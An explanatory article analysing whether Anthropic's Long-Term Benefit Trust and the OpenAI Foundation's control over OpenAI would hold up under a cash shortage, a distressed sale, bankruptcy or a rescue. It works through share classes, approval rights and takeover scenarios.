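# Would AI labs' governance structures survive a distressed sale or rescue?

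## The control structures and the routes a cash-short lab could take

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, are among the world's largest AI developers. Both are for-profit companies with a public mission in their founding documents. An independent trust elects most of Anthropic's board, and a nonprofit foundation appoints all of OpenAI's, so neither company leaves the choice of directors wholly to its stockholders. The companies adopted these structures so that commercial pressure alone would not decide how they develop and release AI. If either ran short of cash, it would have to deal with lenders, rescuers and buyers who want repayment or the technology and may care little about the mission. Whether the structures would bind them depends on company law, bankruptcy law and the wording of a few documents.

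Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is insolvent. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, investors bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion in total (Anthropic, 2026). Before that sale, the company had about $131 billion on hand and a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the first half of the year, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of its registration filing (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz also put its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, about six times the cash. OpenAI filed confidentially for its own IPO in 2026, when CBS News, in *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, gave its value as $852 billion. A high valuation helps a company pay its bills only while investors are willing to buy stock at that price.

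### Who controls a company

In an ordinary American company, the shareholders elect the directors, who choose the chief executive and make the major decisions, including whether to borrow, sell the business or file for bankruptcy. Shareholders usually vote in proportion to their stock, so the biggest investors have the most say. When Anthropic introduced its trust in 2023, it pointed out that only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors. Directors may want to protect the general public, but the public has no way to hold them to it.

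A control share is stock with little or no economic value that carries the power to elect directors or decide votes. The company creates it in its certificate of incorporation (the charter it files with the state) and issues it to a chosen holder, who can pick directors while other people own the profits. Founders and families have long used special stock to keep control of companies they have largely sold, and *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) places Anthropic's share structure in that tradition. Giving such a share to a body with no financial interest in the company is a newer idea.

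When a lab runs out of money, a founder or parent company with control can often put in more cash to defend that control. A trust whose share pays nothing has no such funds, so it can influence a rescue only through the directors it elects and any approvals the charter reserves to it.

### The four devices

Both labs are public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' money, the interests of people affected by the company, and a public purpose stated in the charter. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits in the long run. The PBC form lets directors turn down a high offer but does much less to make them do so. In 2026 the Delaware Court of Chancery confirmed that they need not pursue the highest price to the exclusion of the mission, as Law360's *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public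 Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (2026) explains. However, under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors owe no duty to members of the public on account of the public benefit, and only stockholders with a minimum holding can sue over how directors balance the competing interests. A board that made an informed and disinterested decision to accept a high offer would be hard to challenge.

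Anthropic's second layer is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has seats for five trustees with no financial stake in the company. The trust can appoint and remove four of the seven directors, according to Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026). It therefore chooses most of the people who would negotiate a rescue. Its power over the board comes from Class T stock, which has no economic rights and no vote on matters that go to stockholders generally. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes on those matters through a single share, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Mowshowitz concludes from the same filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

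The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints every director of the business, OpenAI Group PBC, and can replace them at any time. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with the nonprofit, the foundation keeps that power as long as it holds a special class of stock, and during that time the company also needs its written approval to sell material assets. Unlike Anthropic's trust, the foundation is also a large investor. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, it held 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion, when the company reorganised in October 2025, and Microsoft held roughly 27%. The foundation's wealth would be of limited use in a rescue because it is stock in the company that needs rescuing.

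OpenAI's history also shows that a legal power can fail in practice. On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors, Altman was back, and most of the directors behind the dismissal were leaving the board. Stokel-Walker notes that the dynamics of the episode remain in dispute. Still, the board lost even though OpenAI faced neither a default nor a hostile buyer, and a lab short of cash would depend even more on its staff and investors.

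The fourth device limits what investors get for their money. Non-voting stock gives its holder a claim on profits but no vote, except where the law requires one. At Anthropic the holders are mainly strategic business partners, and their shares generally convert to voting stock when they sell to an unaffiliated buyer. Anthropic calls this stock Class N, a name OpenAI uses for its foundation's control stock. A capped return limits how much an investor can earn and sends the excess to the nonprofit. OpenAI used caps until 2025, and all its equity holders now own ordinary stock whose value rises and falls with the company's. Both kinds of limit apply to investors only as shareholders. A cloud provider that owns non-voting stock may also supply the lab's computing power, and the share terms don't affect its rights under the supply contract.

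### Cash, insolvency and the order of payment

A company is short of cash when the money it expects to receive will not cover its upcoming bills, even if it is worth far more than it owes. Insolvency is a legal condition. One test is whether the company's debts exceed the fair value of its property, and the other is whether it can pay its debts as they fall due. Saavedra and Hopkins, writing for the law firm Weil, explain that the Bankruptcy Code uses the first test for corporations. But under the chapter of the U.S. Code (2023) on collecting debts owed to the federal government, a debtor that generally fails to pay on time is presumed insolvent.

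Experts can disagree widely about fair value. In the bankruptcy of the retailer Heilig-Meyers, which Saavedra and Hopkins recount, one expert found the company insolvent by more than $330 million and the opposing expert found it solvent by about $218 million. Both used accepted methods. The judge's main criticism was that the first expert had valued the business as if it were being broken up, when it was still operating. The judge drew up a new balance sheet and decided that the company had been solvent. The gap would probably be wider for an AI lab, because its value as a working business rests on expected growth and on researchers who could leave within weeks, while its assets might fetch only a fraction of that value if sold separately.

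When a solvent company needs cash, its shareholders still own something of value, and the ordinary rules on boards and votes govern what happens to it. Once the company's debts exceed its value, any further loss falls on its creditors.

US bankruptcy law sets the order in which creditors and shareholders are paid, which the Supreme Court described in *Czyzewski v. Jevic Holding* (2017). Secured creditors, the lenders with a claim on particular assets, come first and take the proceeds of those assets. Certain claims for taxes and wages follow, then general unsecured creditors. Shareholders come last and receive nothing until everyone ahead of them has been paid in full.

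Suppose a lab owes $40 billion to lenders with a claim on its chips and $60 billion to suppliers and bondholders with no such claim. The chips sell for $40 billion and everything else sells for $30 billion. Leaving taxes and wages aside, the secured lenders recover all their money, the unsecured creditors get 50 cents on the dollar, and the shareholders get nothing. The business would have to sell for another $30 billion before shareholders could receive anything.

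A right attached to stock is weak in bankruptcy because creditors' claims come from loans and contracts, and they need no shareholder's permission to be paid. The stock itself may also disappear. The US Securities and Exchange Commission warns in its *Investor Bulletin* on bankruptcy that a reorganisation usually cancels the old common stock and gives the new shares to creditors. Creditors taking over a lab would have good reason to demand the removal of a control share, since they would want to choose the company's board themselves. They would have this reason even though it could be argued that the share should survive, because it has no monetary value and keeping it takes no cash from anyone.

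The right does not end as soon as a company's debts exceed its value, though. According to the U.S. Courts' *Chapter 11* guide, management usually stays in charge during a reorganisation, and only the company may propose a plan for the first 120 days, a period the court can shorten or extend to as much as 18 months. Directors chosen by the trust or the foundation could therefore still take part in negotiations with creditors over the company's future.

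### The routes out of a cash shortage

A lab that needed money would probably start with the options that leave its board the most choice, and the first of these is new investment. The company issues stock or borrows, and existing holders keep their shares, though their stakes may be diluted. Anthropic's flotation, with a private placement alongside it, is an example of this route in good times. An investor has more bargaining power when the lab is short of cash, and may ask for board seats, vetoes or changes to the control share.

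If investors will not pay enough, the lab could make a licence-and-hire deal, in which a larger firm licenses its technology and hires its key staff without buying the company. The lab receives cash and survives as a corporation with its charter and control share in place, but it may lose the people who built its models.

In a negotiated sale, the board agrees to sell the company or most of its business. A buyer of the shares acquires the corporation with its debts and charter, while a buyer of the assets can take the models and contracts without acquiring the corporation itself. Some sales also require a class vote, in which the holders of one class of stock must separately approve the transaction.

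After a default, a secured creditor can seize the assets the lab pledged. A lab can default without missing a payment. Loan and supply contracts often contain a change-of-control clause, which lets the lender or supplier demand repayment or end the contract if control of the company changes, so a rescue that replaced the people in control could trigger the lenders' rights.

Chapter 11, the part of US bankruptcy law under which a company keeps operating while it is reorganised or sold, puts most seizures on hold. Both the company and creditors who meet certain requirements can file for it, so a board loyal to the mission could not always prevent a case. Once a case starts, the company needs the court's permission to sell anything outside its ordinary business, and new lenders may gain priority over older unsecured ones. The case can end in a reorganisation plan. If the plan is contested, the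 absolute priority rule leaves shareholders with nothing unless creditors are paid in full or consent. The company can also sell its business in a free-and-clear sale, which passes assets to the buyer without most earlier claims on them.

Government rescue comes last on the assumption that officials would wait for private funding to fail, but they might step in earlier if they thought a lab's models or staff were too important to lose. A government could lend, guarantee debts or take shares, and it could attach conditions that no private investor would. The other routes may not follow this order either. A lender's threat to seize assets can push a board into a sale, and a company can enter chapter 11 with a buyer already lined up.

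### Three questions for each route

The first question for each route is whose consent the transaction needs, because a right of approval matters only if someone has to ask for it. A company that wants to sell OpenAI's main assets needs the foundation's consent, but a lender that collects chips after a default may not need it. Even when consent is required, it can be a formality. A foundation can hardly use its veto if the alternative to an unwelcome buyer is a missed payroll.

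If the people in charge of a lab abandoned its mission, others could try to enforce it. Anthropic's trustees could replace directors, provided they acted before a deal closed. Stockholders with large enough holdings could sue, though in a distressed sale most of them would be trying to save their money. OpenAI's nonprofit must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control. Each would need to learn of a deal in time and have both the legal standing and the will to oppose it.

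The last question is whether the obligation follows the models, staff and compute to their new owner. A lab's charter binds the corporation, but most of what makes the corporation valuable can leave it. The company can license or sell its trained models, its researchers can resign, and a supplier can lease its chips to someone else. A buyer of assets would take on the mission only if the contract of sale, a regulator or a court imposed it. OpenAI's memorandum with California applies, by its terms, only to the parties that signed it, so a new owner of the models would have to make its own promises to the state.

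## Anthropic: who can approve a sale and who can remove its trust

A buyer or rescuer of Anthropic would need to win over two groups that own little or none of it. The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust choose four of the seven directors, and the seven co-founders hold a majority of the general stockholder vote, which fills the other three seats. Popular AI (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the two groups can together elect the whole board. Someone who bought every Anthropic share on the stock market could not elect any directors as long as the founders voted together.

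These powers come from five classes of common stock, which Anthropic described in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors and other ordinary stockholders | Yes | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Yes | None, except where the law requires one |
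| F | The founders, through one share | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The trust, through one share | No | Elects and removes the majority of directors, with no general vote |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Certain limited matters only |

According to the amended S-1, the trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove the Class T directors", but its Class T stock "does not otherwise have voting rights with respect to matters submitted to stockholders generally". A merger is one of those matters, so on this wording the trust has no ordinary vote on whether to sell the company. Delaware law gives a class of stock its own vote on a charter amendment that would harm its powers, but whether a merger can bypass that vote depends on how the company drafted the charter.

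### The founders' single share

The Class F share belongs to a limited liability company, the Founder LLC, whose first members are the seven co-founders. Their own stakes would not give them control; Dario Amodei, the chief executive, owns only about 2% of Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. Anthropic says the reason for the arrangement is that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", a statement Reuters reporters quote in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026).

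The share gives the founders 50.1% of the general vote and leaves Class A holders 49.9%, however many other shares exist. When Anthropic issues more Class A stock, the founders' votes increase in proportion, so a rescuer cannot dilute them by buying new shares. Even a rescuer that owned 80% of Class A would have only 39.9% of the general vote.

This protects the founders from impatient investors, which Anthropic may have. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) expected the company to spend its first years on the market asking investors for patience. Stockholders who lose patience cannot vote the founders out, but they can sell, which lowers the share price and makes it more expensive to raise new money.

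The founders have to agree with each other. If a majority of those still at the company cannot settle how to vote the Class F share, its votes generally follow those of the Class A holders, as Popular AI explains. The rescuer with 80% of Class A would then win easily, because the founders' 50.1% would divide in the same proportion as everyone else's 49.9%. A distressed sale could well split the founders, since some might prefer a buyer with money and others a smaller, independent company. The Class A votes would then decide the matter, including some that Amodei controls for other shareholders. According to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026), two charities have given him irrevocable authority to vote their shares.

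The founders' control may also be temporary. Once most of the co-founders have gone and the Class F stock no longer exists, the board will divide into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms, according to the Reuters report in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* American companies once favoured such staggered terms as a defence against hostile takeovers, because a buyer cannot replace all the directors at one annual meeting. With the Class F stock gone, Class A holders would control the general vote and could fill the three seats it decides. The trust would keep its four seats, and Mowshowitz expects it to run Anthropic from that point on.

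The founders' voting control could end early in a cash crisis. A rival might end it by hiring most of the founders, without buying any stock. The company would then have a trust-elected board majority, public stockholders and few of its founders.

### The trust's majority

Under the original design, the trustees could elect a growing number of directors over time, as John Morley and colleagues, lawyers who helped design the trust, explained in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). In 2024 the board had five seats, and the trust was due to gain the right to fill two of them in July and three in November, according to the website AI Lab Watch's reading of the charter at the time, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* (2024). The trust has had the right to elect four of seven directors since February 2026, according to Zinner's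 *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026).

The trust's right to elect four directors gives it less power when one of those seats is empty. Jay Kreps left the board in May 2026, and the trust still had not filled his seat on 7 October, when the pseudonymous LessWrong writer loops (2026) described the pre-flotation board in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. The trust had chosen three of the six remaining directors, and the stockholders had chosen the other three. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke any tie if they were a director and had no conflict of interest in the vote. The trust therefore lacked a working majority for more than four months. The trustees could have restored it at any time by appointing someone, but a company in trouble may not wait for them to finish a search.

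Zinner also reports that the trustees need additional approval to fill one of the trust's four seats. Without it, they could be sure of filling only three of the seven seats, the same number as the general vote fills.

The existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote, after giving notice to the board's nominating and governance committee. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. The trust had four trustees and one vacancy when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. Ordinary investors have no part in choosing trustees, but one founder, Anthropic's president Daniela Amodei, hears of appointments in advance because she sits on the nominating committee. KSL notes that Nasdaq would normally require that committee to be independent, and that Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power over the board makes it a "controlled company".

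Anthropic describes the trustees as experts in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the trust, comes from global health. The astrophysicist Chris Stubbs joined in October 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Mowshowitz considers the trustees better suited to good corporate governance than to AI safety. A distressed sale would require skills different from both. The trustees would probably depend on outside advisers, and they might have days to assess a proposal that the company's bankers had worked on for weeks.

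Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) calls the trust opaque and reports that it can stop company decisions, but its influence is mostly indirect. Popular AI reads the S-1 as giving the trust and its trustees no authority over day-to-day management or strategy. They choose directors and give advice. To block a loan secured by the company's most valuable assets, the trustees would have to persuade their directors to vote against it or find directors who would.

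### A proposed merger, step by step

Suppose Anthropic has enough cash for three months and a larger technology company offers to buy it through a merger. Under Delaware law, the board would ordinarily have to approve the merger agreement. Stockholders with a majority of the voting power would then have to adopt it.

If every seat is filled and the four trust-elected directors vote against the merger, it fails even if the other three support it. If one of the four changed sides, the merger would go to the stockholders. A director could do this without being disloyal to the trust, because directors owe their duties to the company and have to use their own judgment. A director whom the trustees picked for caution about AI might conclude that a sale would serve the mission better than running out of money.

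The trustees could remove that director and appoint another, but they would need to do it quickly. Once the company has signed a merger agreement, it is still bound by that agreement under a new board and may have to pay damages for breaking it. The trustees' power over a sale therefore depends a good deal on when they learn of it.

The charter in force before the flotation required Anthropic to notify the trust before it took certain steps. According to loops, these included transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the company's shares. The rule on shares would cover most purchases of the whole company. The rule on models could matter if Anthropic remained independent but raised money by handing a powerful model to a partner. Notice is weaker than a right of approval, since the company can go ahead once it has notified the trust. As loops understands it, the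 requirement is meant to give the trust time to act through its directors.

If the board approves the merger, the founders decide the stockholder vote. Their 50.1% is enough to approve or block the merger even if every Class A holder disagrees. Neither investors facing a heavy loss nor the trust-elected directors could then force a sale, even if the directors had concluded that selling was the only way to keep the models under responsible control.

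The founders cannot start a merger alone, because the board must approve it before it goes to the stockholders. The trust's directors and the founders can each block a sale. If they disagree, Anthropic stays independent and keeps spending its cash.

The two are less evenly matched on decisions that don't go to stockholders. A board can usually borrow money, pledge assets and replace the chief executive by a simple majority. Before the flotation, according to loops, Anthropic's board could also issue stock that the charter had already authorised, although some issues triggered anti-dilution protections unless a particular investor-elected director approved. A company short of cash would take many of these decisions before anyone proposed a merger. Four trust-elected directors voting together could control these decisions without the founders' votes, and could commit the company to a particular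 lender.

### Changing or removing the trust

A deadlock over a sale would end if one side found a way to remove the other. In 2023 Morley and colleagues described three ways to amend the trust. The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change. The trustees and the directors could also agree on one, but only until the trustees gained the power to elect most of the board, which they now have. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could amend the trust without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority was to grow as the company gained experience with the trust and developed more powerful technology.

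*Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* separately protected the Class T share. In the 2024 version, changing the share's terms required a vote that met a special threshold and the support of at least 75% of the board, which meant four directors on a board of five. Once the trust had chosen three of the five, at least two of those three would have had to agree.

By October 2026 the rule on converting the share was stricter. According to loops's reading of that month's charter, Anthropic could convert Class T into ordinary common stock only with the consent of the trust and of supermajorities of several classes of stockholders. loops found nothing in the charter that would let other stockholders override the trust, and inferred that any such power had to be in the trust agreement, which was not yet public.

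If that is right, the charter protected the share well but the trust's independence less well. The strength of a right of consent depends on the independence of the people who exercise it. A rescuer's lawyers would probably read the trust agreement first, because stockholders who can rewrite it can change who those people are, or what they are allowed to refuse, without amending the charter.

Anthropic filed the trust agreement and the founders' agreement with its S-1, according to Rijo. On Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which implies that the founders cannot do so alone. This reading is a better guide to the current position than the 2023 description, which predates both the founders' share and the employee stock. The employees' role fits Popular AI's description of Class E, which votes on specified protections. But to "overrule"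 the trust could mean reversing a decision, changing its powers or abolishing it, and each might need a different majority. Anyone planning a rescue would need the exact vote for each from the charter and the trust agreement.

Because of the Class F share, all holders other than the founders together have only 49.9% of the general votes, which is short of any supermajority. If the founders voted in favor, a proposal would need about a third of the Class A votes to reach two-thirds of the total, or about 70% of them to reach 85%. A hostile buyer could not reach either threshold just by buying shares on the market.

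If the founders wanted to accept the merger described above and the trust's directors refused, the founders could ask the employees to help overrule the trust. If this gave the founders a board that favoured the sale, they could then adopt the merger with their own 50.1%. The trust's refusal would hold only if enough employees supported the trust.

Employees of a company that might soon miss its payroll have good reasons to accept a rescue. The buyer could strengthen those reasons by promising to keep staff on, or by making its offer conditional on a vote against the trust. OpenAI's staff had no formal power over the board's decision to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, but they helped to reverse it. Anthropic's employees would have votes and could also threaten to resign. But many of them presumably joined because of the company's mission, and they might defend the trust against a buyer they distrusted.

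The result could also depend on who was still there to vote. An employee who joins a rival loses the Class E stock, according to Rijo. If a competitor hired hundreds of researchers while the company was struggling, those researchers would have no say in what happened to the trust, and the people who stayed would decide. They might be the most committed to the mission, but they would also lose the most if the company closed.

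Anthropic has also planned for the trust losing its Class T stock. If someone with no commitment to the mission acquired it, the directors would still have to follow the filing's "provisions relating to our public benefit purpose", as quoted by KSL. The company would remain a public benefit corporation, but its directors would no longer answer to trustees who could remove them for neglecting the mission.

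### Who can enforce a purpose trust

In most trusts, the trustees look after property for beneficiaries, who can sue if the trustees misuse it. A purpose trust has an aim instead of beneficiaries, so someone else needs the right to sue the trustees. If the purpose is charitable, the state attorney general usually has that right. Anthropic's trust is a purpose trust, but its designers did not set it up as a charitable one.

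The company can sue to enforce the trust, and so can groups of stockholders who have held a large enough percentage of its equity for long enough, according to a passage by Morley and colleagues that Zach Stein-Perlman quotes in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024). Members of the public cannot. Neither the company nor the stockholders are likely to defend the mission in a distressed sale. The company acts through its board, and the trust elects most of the board, so if the trustees and their directors both accepted a bad deal, the company would have no reason to sue. Long-standing stockholders would be independent enough to sue, but they would mainly want their money back, so they would be more likely to sue trustees for blocking an offer than for letting one through.

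The trustees' own duties also give them reason to accept a sale. According to Morley and colleagues, they must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic combines the pursuit of profit with its mission, much as the directors must. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic likewise describes trustees who are independent enough to balance the public's interests with those of its stockholders. If the trustees turned down the only offer and let the stock become worthless, they would have to defend that choice to people with the right to sue them. Accepting the offer, after taking advice and winning a few promises about safety, would be much easier to defend.

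### The dispute over the trust's power

Stein-Perlman argued that the trust might be powerless, mainly because a supermajority of stockholders can act without the trustees. In 2024 Anthropic had published little about the trust, and what it had disclosed suggested that stockholders could overrule, change or abolish it. Stein-Perlman said the company had not shown that the trust could do anything its stockholders disliked.

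Critics could also argue that the trust might be removed by an activist investor, meaning one who buys a stake to change how a company is run, if that investor collected enough shares to reach the supermajority. The investor could then replace the management with people who put profit first and sell out once the price had risen. This would be easier if a few large investors already held much of the stock, because the activist would have fewer people to persuade. One suggested remedy was to require the agreement of many independent stockholders, or to give large holdings less weight.

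Morley and colleagues had defended the provision before Stein-Perlman wrote, calling it "a kind of failsafe" against the actions of the trustees and a protection for the stockholders. Trustees with no money at stake could make a serious mistake, they argued, and investors would have to live with the result if there were no way to correct it. Investors might also have refused to fund a company that a handful of unpaid or misguided outsiders could ruin. The designers presented the trust as a modest experiment and expected it to become harder to remove as the stakes grew.

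Both sides had a point, and they disagreed partly about whether to worry more about mistakes by the trustees or by the stockholders. The failsafe is most useful if the trustees are wrong and the stockholders are right. But in a cash shortage, investors trying to save what they can could use it to remove the trust just when it might have a deal to refuse.

The 2026 filings addressed some of the criticism. The trust agreement is now public, and the trust has the right to elect a majority of the directors. The founders' share largely prevents an activist from winning a general vote, because outside investors cannot form a majority without the founders. The founders' share also weakens the criticism, reported in June by Gioino (2026) in *Harvard Law*, that Anthropic was about to sell a safety mission that Wall Street could veto. The largest strategic partners hold mainly non-voting stock, so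 they have even less formal power over the trust than public shareholders do.

Stein-Perlman's question now applies mainly to the people inside the company. The trust has far more protection from a hostile buyer than it appeared to have in 2024. It has much less protection from a buyer the founders and employees want, which is the kind most likely to succeed when a company is running out of money.

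## OpenAI: what the foundation controls and how it could lose control

The OpenAI Foundation can both choose the company's directors and refuse a sale, powers that Anthropic divides between its trust and its founders. This gives the foundation more control over the company than Anthropic's trust has. However, nearly all of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and its grants depend on the company's value.

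### The October 2025 recapitalisation

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, which the nonprofit managed. In December 2024 it proposed to separate the two, so that a PBC would run the business and the nonprofit would do charitable work in fields such as health care and education. The nonprofit would have had only the powers of a minority shareholder, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by a group of lawyers and advocates that includes a former OpenAI employee. After pressure from the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI changed the plan and left the nonprofit in control. It completed the recapitalisation on 28 October 2025.

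The nonprofit still gave up part of the mission's priority over profit, which once applied to every decision and now applies only to decisions about safety and security. On everything else, the directors balance the mission against stockholders' financial interests, as the directors of any PBC do. Not For Private Gain warned in May 2025 that the new company's directors would have no primary duty to the mission unless the charter gave them one. The attorneys general obtained such a clause, but only for safety and security.

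The recapitalisation also gave the nonprofit a much larger share of the company. Press reports in 2023 put its stake at about 2%, plus a right to any profits above the investors' caps. After the recapitalisation it held 26%. Fortune (2025) valued Microsoft's slightly larger stake at about $135 billion. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion from investors who valued the company at $852 billion. If OpenAI issued new shares for the whole amount, the foundation's stake fell to 22.3%, as Not For Private Gain (2026) calculated, but rose in value to about $190 billion.

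| Holder | October 2025 | After March 2026 (estimate) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | 22.3% |
| Microsoft | Roughly 27% | About 23%, if it bought no new shares |
| Current and former employees and other investors | 47% | About 55% |

The foundation also holds a warrant, a contractual right to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The warrant would be worth very little in a cash shortage.

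An IPO would probably dilute the foundation's stake again. When OpenAI announced its confidential filing in June 2026, it had not decided on the timing, according to *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026). O'Brien quotes the analyst Nate Elliott, who thought the company had few other sources of the capital it needs. The public cannot yet check whether an IPO would leave the foundation's powers unchanged. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm that those powers would survive, and reported that the company had not amended its charter since the recapitalisation.

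### What the Class N stock controls

The foundation's power over the board comes from its Class N stock, which is separate from the common stock that makes up its 26% stake. *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy, 2026) describes the Class N stock as a single special share. The charter authorises more than 23 billion shares, according to Donovan's *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*, but only the Class N share carries the right to appoint directors. Fortune (2026) therefore confused ownership with control when it described the nonprofit as having "ceded 74% control" in the recapitalisation.

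That share also gives the foundation the approval rights listed in its memorandum with the California Attorney General. These rights cover most ways of selling the company but few ways of financing it.

| Decision by OpenAI Group PBC | Foundation's written approval under the memorandum |
| --- | --- |
| Agree to or complete a sale of the company or of its material assets | Required |
| Change the mission or the corporate governance guidelines | Required |
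| Issue more Class N stock | Required |
| Issue or create stock that votes on the election of directors | Required, with an exception for Class B common stock |
| Change the charter or bylaws in a way that hurts Class N more than other stock | Required |
| Issue stock with no vote on the election of directors | Not listed |
| Borrow money, pledge assets or sign supply contracts | Not listed |
| File for bankruptcy | Not listed |

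The memorandum's term for a sale of the company is "Deemed Liquidation Event". In venture-backed companies, this usually means a merger in which the existing owners lose their majority, or a sale or exclusive licence of substantially all the assets. The company needs approval before it signs a binding agreement, so OpenAI's foundation should have its say first, whereas Anthropic's trustees could find that their directors had already committed the company to a merger.

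The exception for Class B lets the company issue that stock to pay for an acquisition, or authorise more of it, without the foundation's approval. The foundation's main power over other decisions not on the list is to replace the directors who make them. The company's full documents describe the approval rights in more detail and could add to them, so a lender would want to read those documents before relying on the board's signature alone.

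### The safety committee's power over releases

The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order the company to reduce a model's risks or stop its release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The attorneys general required the company and the foundation to sign a contract giving the committee an approval right over the company's actions on safety and security. They also required a charter clause requiring the company's directors to consider only the mission on these issues, not the stockholders' financial interests.

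The committee has used this power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a foundation director with no seat on the company's board, testified in May 2026 that it had formally requested delays to two models and had delayed others by asking for more information. According to Not For Private Gain, he also testified that the company had not resisted. Such requests would be harder to make during a cash shortage, because delaying a model would delay revenue that the company might not be able to wait for.

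The committee might also be able to claim a say in a sale. Handing powerful models to a buyer with weak security could count as a safety and security issue. The directors would then have to judge that part of the deal without regard to price, and the committee could refuse its approval. But Bracy points out that the company's articles do not define "safety and security decisions", and OpenAI has not published its own interpretation. A board that wanted to sell would have good reason to treat the choice of buyer as a business decision and leave the committee to review the security arrangements afterwards.

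### What would end the foundation's control

Under the memorandum, only the foundation's board can give up the Class N stock on which its rights depend. The foundation could sell all its common stock and still appoint the directors. Stockholders could not convert the Class N share into ordinary stock without the foundation's approval, even through a merger, because the conversion would harm Class N in particular.

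The foundation would therefore lose control mainly by agreeing to give it up. A buyer or rescuer could make its offer conditional on the foundation surrendering or transferring the share. The foundation would have to give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to an amendment that removed its sole right to appoint directors, but its board would make the decision.

Other stockholders have one way to weaken the foundation's hold on the board. Only the foundation can appoint directors, but the other stockholders can remove them by a two-thirds vote, according to Not For Private Gain's reading of the charter. They can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, or three of the nine directors OpenAI had in September 2026, and the foundation would choose the replacements.

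If votes follow the ownership estimates above, the other stockholders would need about 86% of the votes that the foundation does not hold, which they could not reach without Microsoft. If a rescuer bought enough new stock to own half the company, the foundation's stake would fall to about 11%. If that stock carried a vote on removing directors, the rescuer would need support from holders of only another 17% of the shares.

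The rescuer still could not appoint directors, but it could remove the three most opposed to its plans, and the others would know they might be next. Not For Private Gain warns that stockholders could use this power against directors who seem too devoted to the mission. In a cash shortage, the annual limit would give the foundation some protection, since the company's fate would probably be settled before stockholders could remove a majority.

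### A takeover offer, step by step

Suppose OpenAI has three months of cash left, and a larger technology company offers to buy it through a merger for $300 billion, about a third of its March 2026 valuation.

The company's board can reject the offer, open talks, choose bankers and share information with the buyer on its own, but it needs the foundation's written approval before it signs a deal. The 21-day notice period for California's attorney general starts only once the foundation has supplied all the material facts, so a buyer that is slow to disclose its financing or its plans for the models could use up much of the company's remaining time. Delaware's attorney general must also receive advance notice of significant changes in governance, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

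The merger would also need a majority of the stockholder vote. The foundation and Microsoft together hold an estimated 45% of the shares, so if both opposed the deal, the buyer would need the support of more than 90% of the other shares. Microsoft might oppose the deal because it has rights to OpenAI's technology until 2032 and might not want a rival to own the company.

OpenAI would need money while the merger was pending, and the buyer could offer a loan secured by OpenAI's chips or models. OpenAI does not need the foundation's approval to borrow or pledge assets. By the time the foundation decided on the merger, the buyer could already be OpenAI's main lender, and refusing the merger could lead to a default. To keep a free choice, the foundation would have to examine the loan before OpenAI accepted it and be ready to replace the directors who favoured it.

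If the foundation refused and the company survived, the buyer could try to buy shares directly from Microsoft, employees and other investors. Even if it bought every share the foundation did not own, it could not appoint any directors. This protection may have been deliberate. Not For Private Gain cites a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering special powers for the nonprofit. The newspaper suggested that one motive was to fend off an unsolicited takeover bid. OpenAI had Elon Musk in mind as the bidder.

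### The same people on both boards

These steps protect the mission only if the foundation might decide differently from the company. In early September 2026 the foundation had ten directors, and all except Kolter also sat on the company's board. They included Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, and two banking chief executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY. Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* that Vélez and Vince had joined in July.

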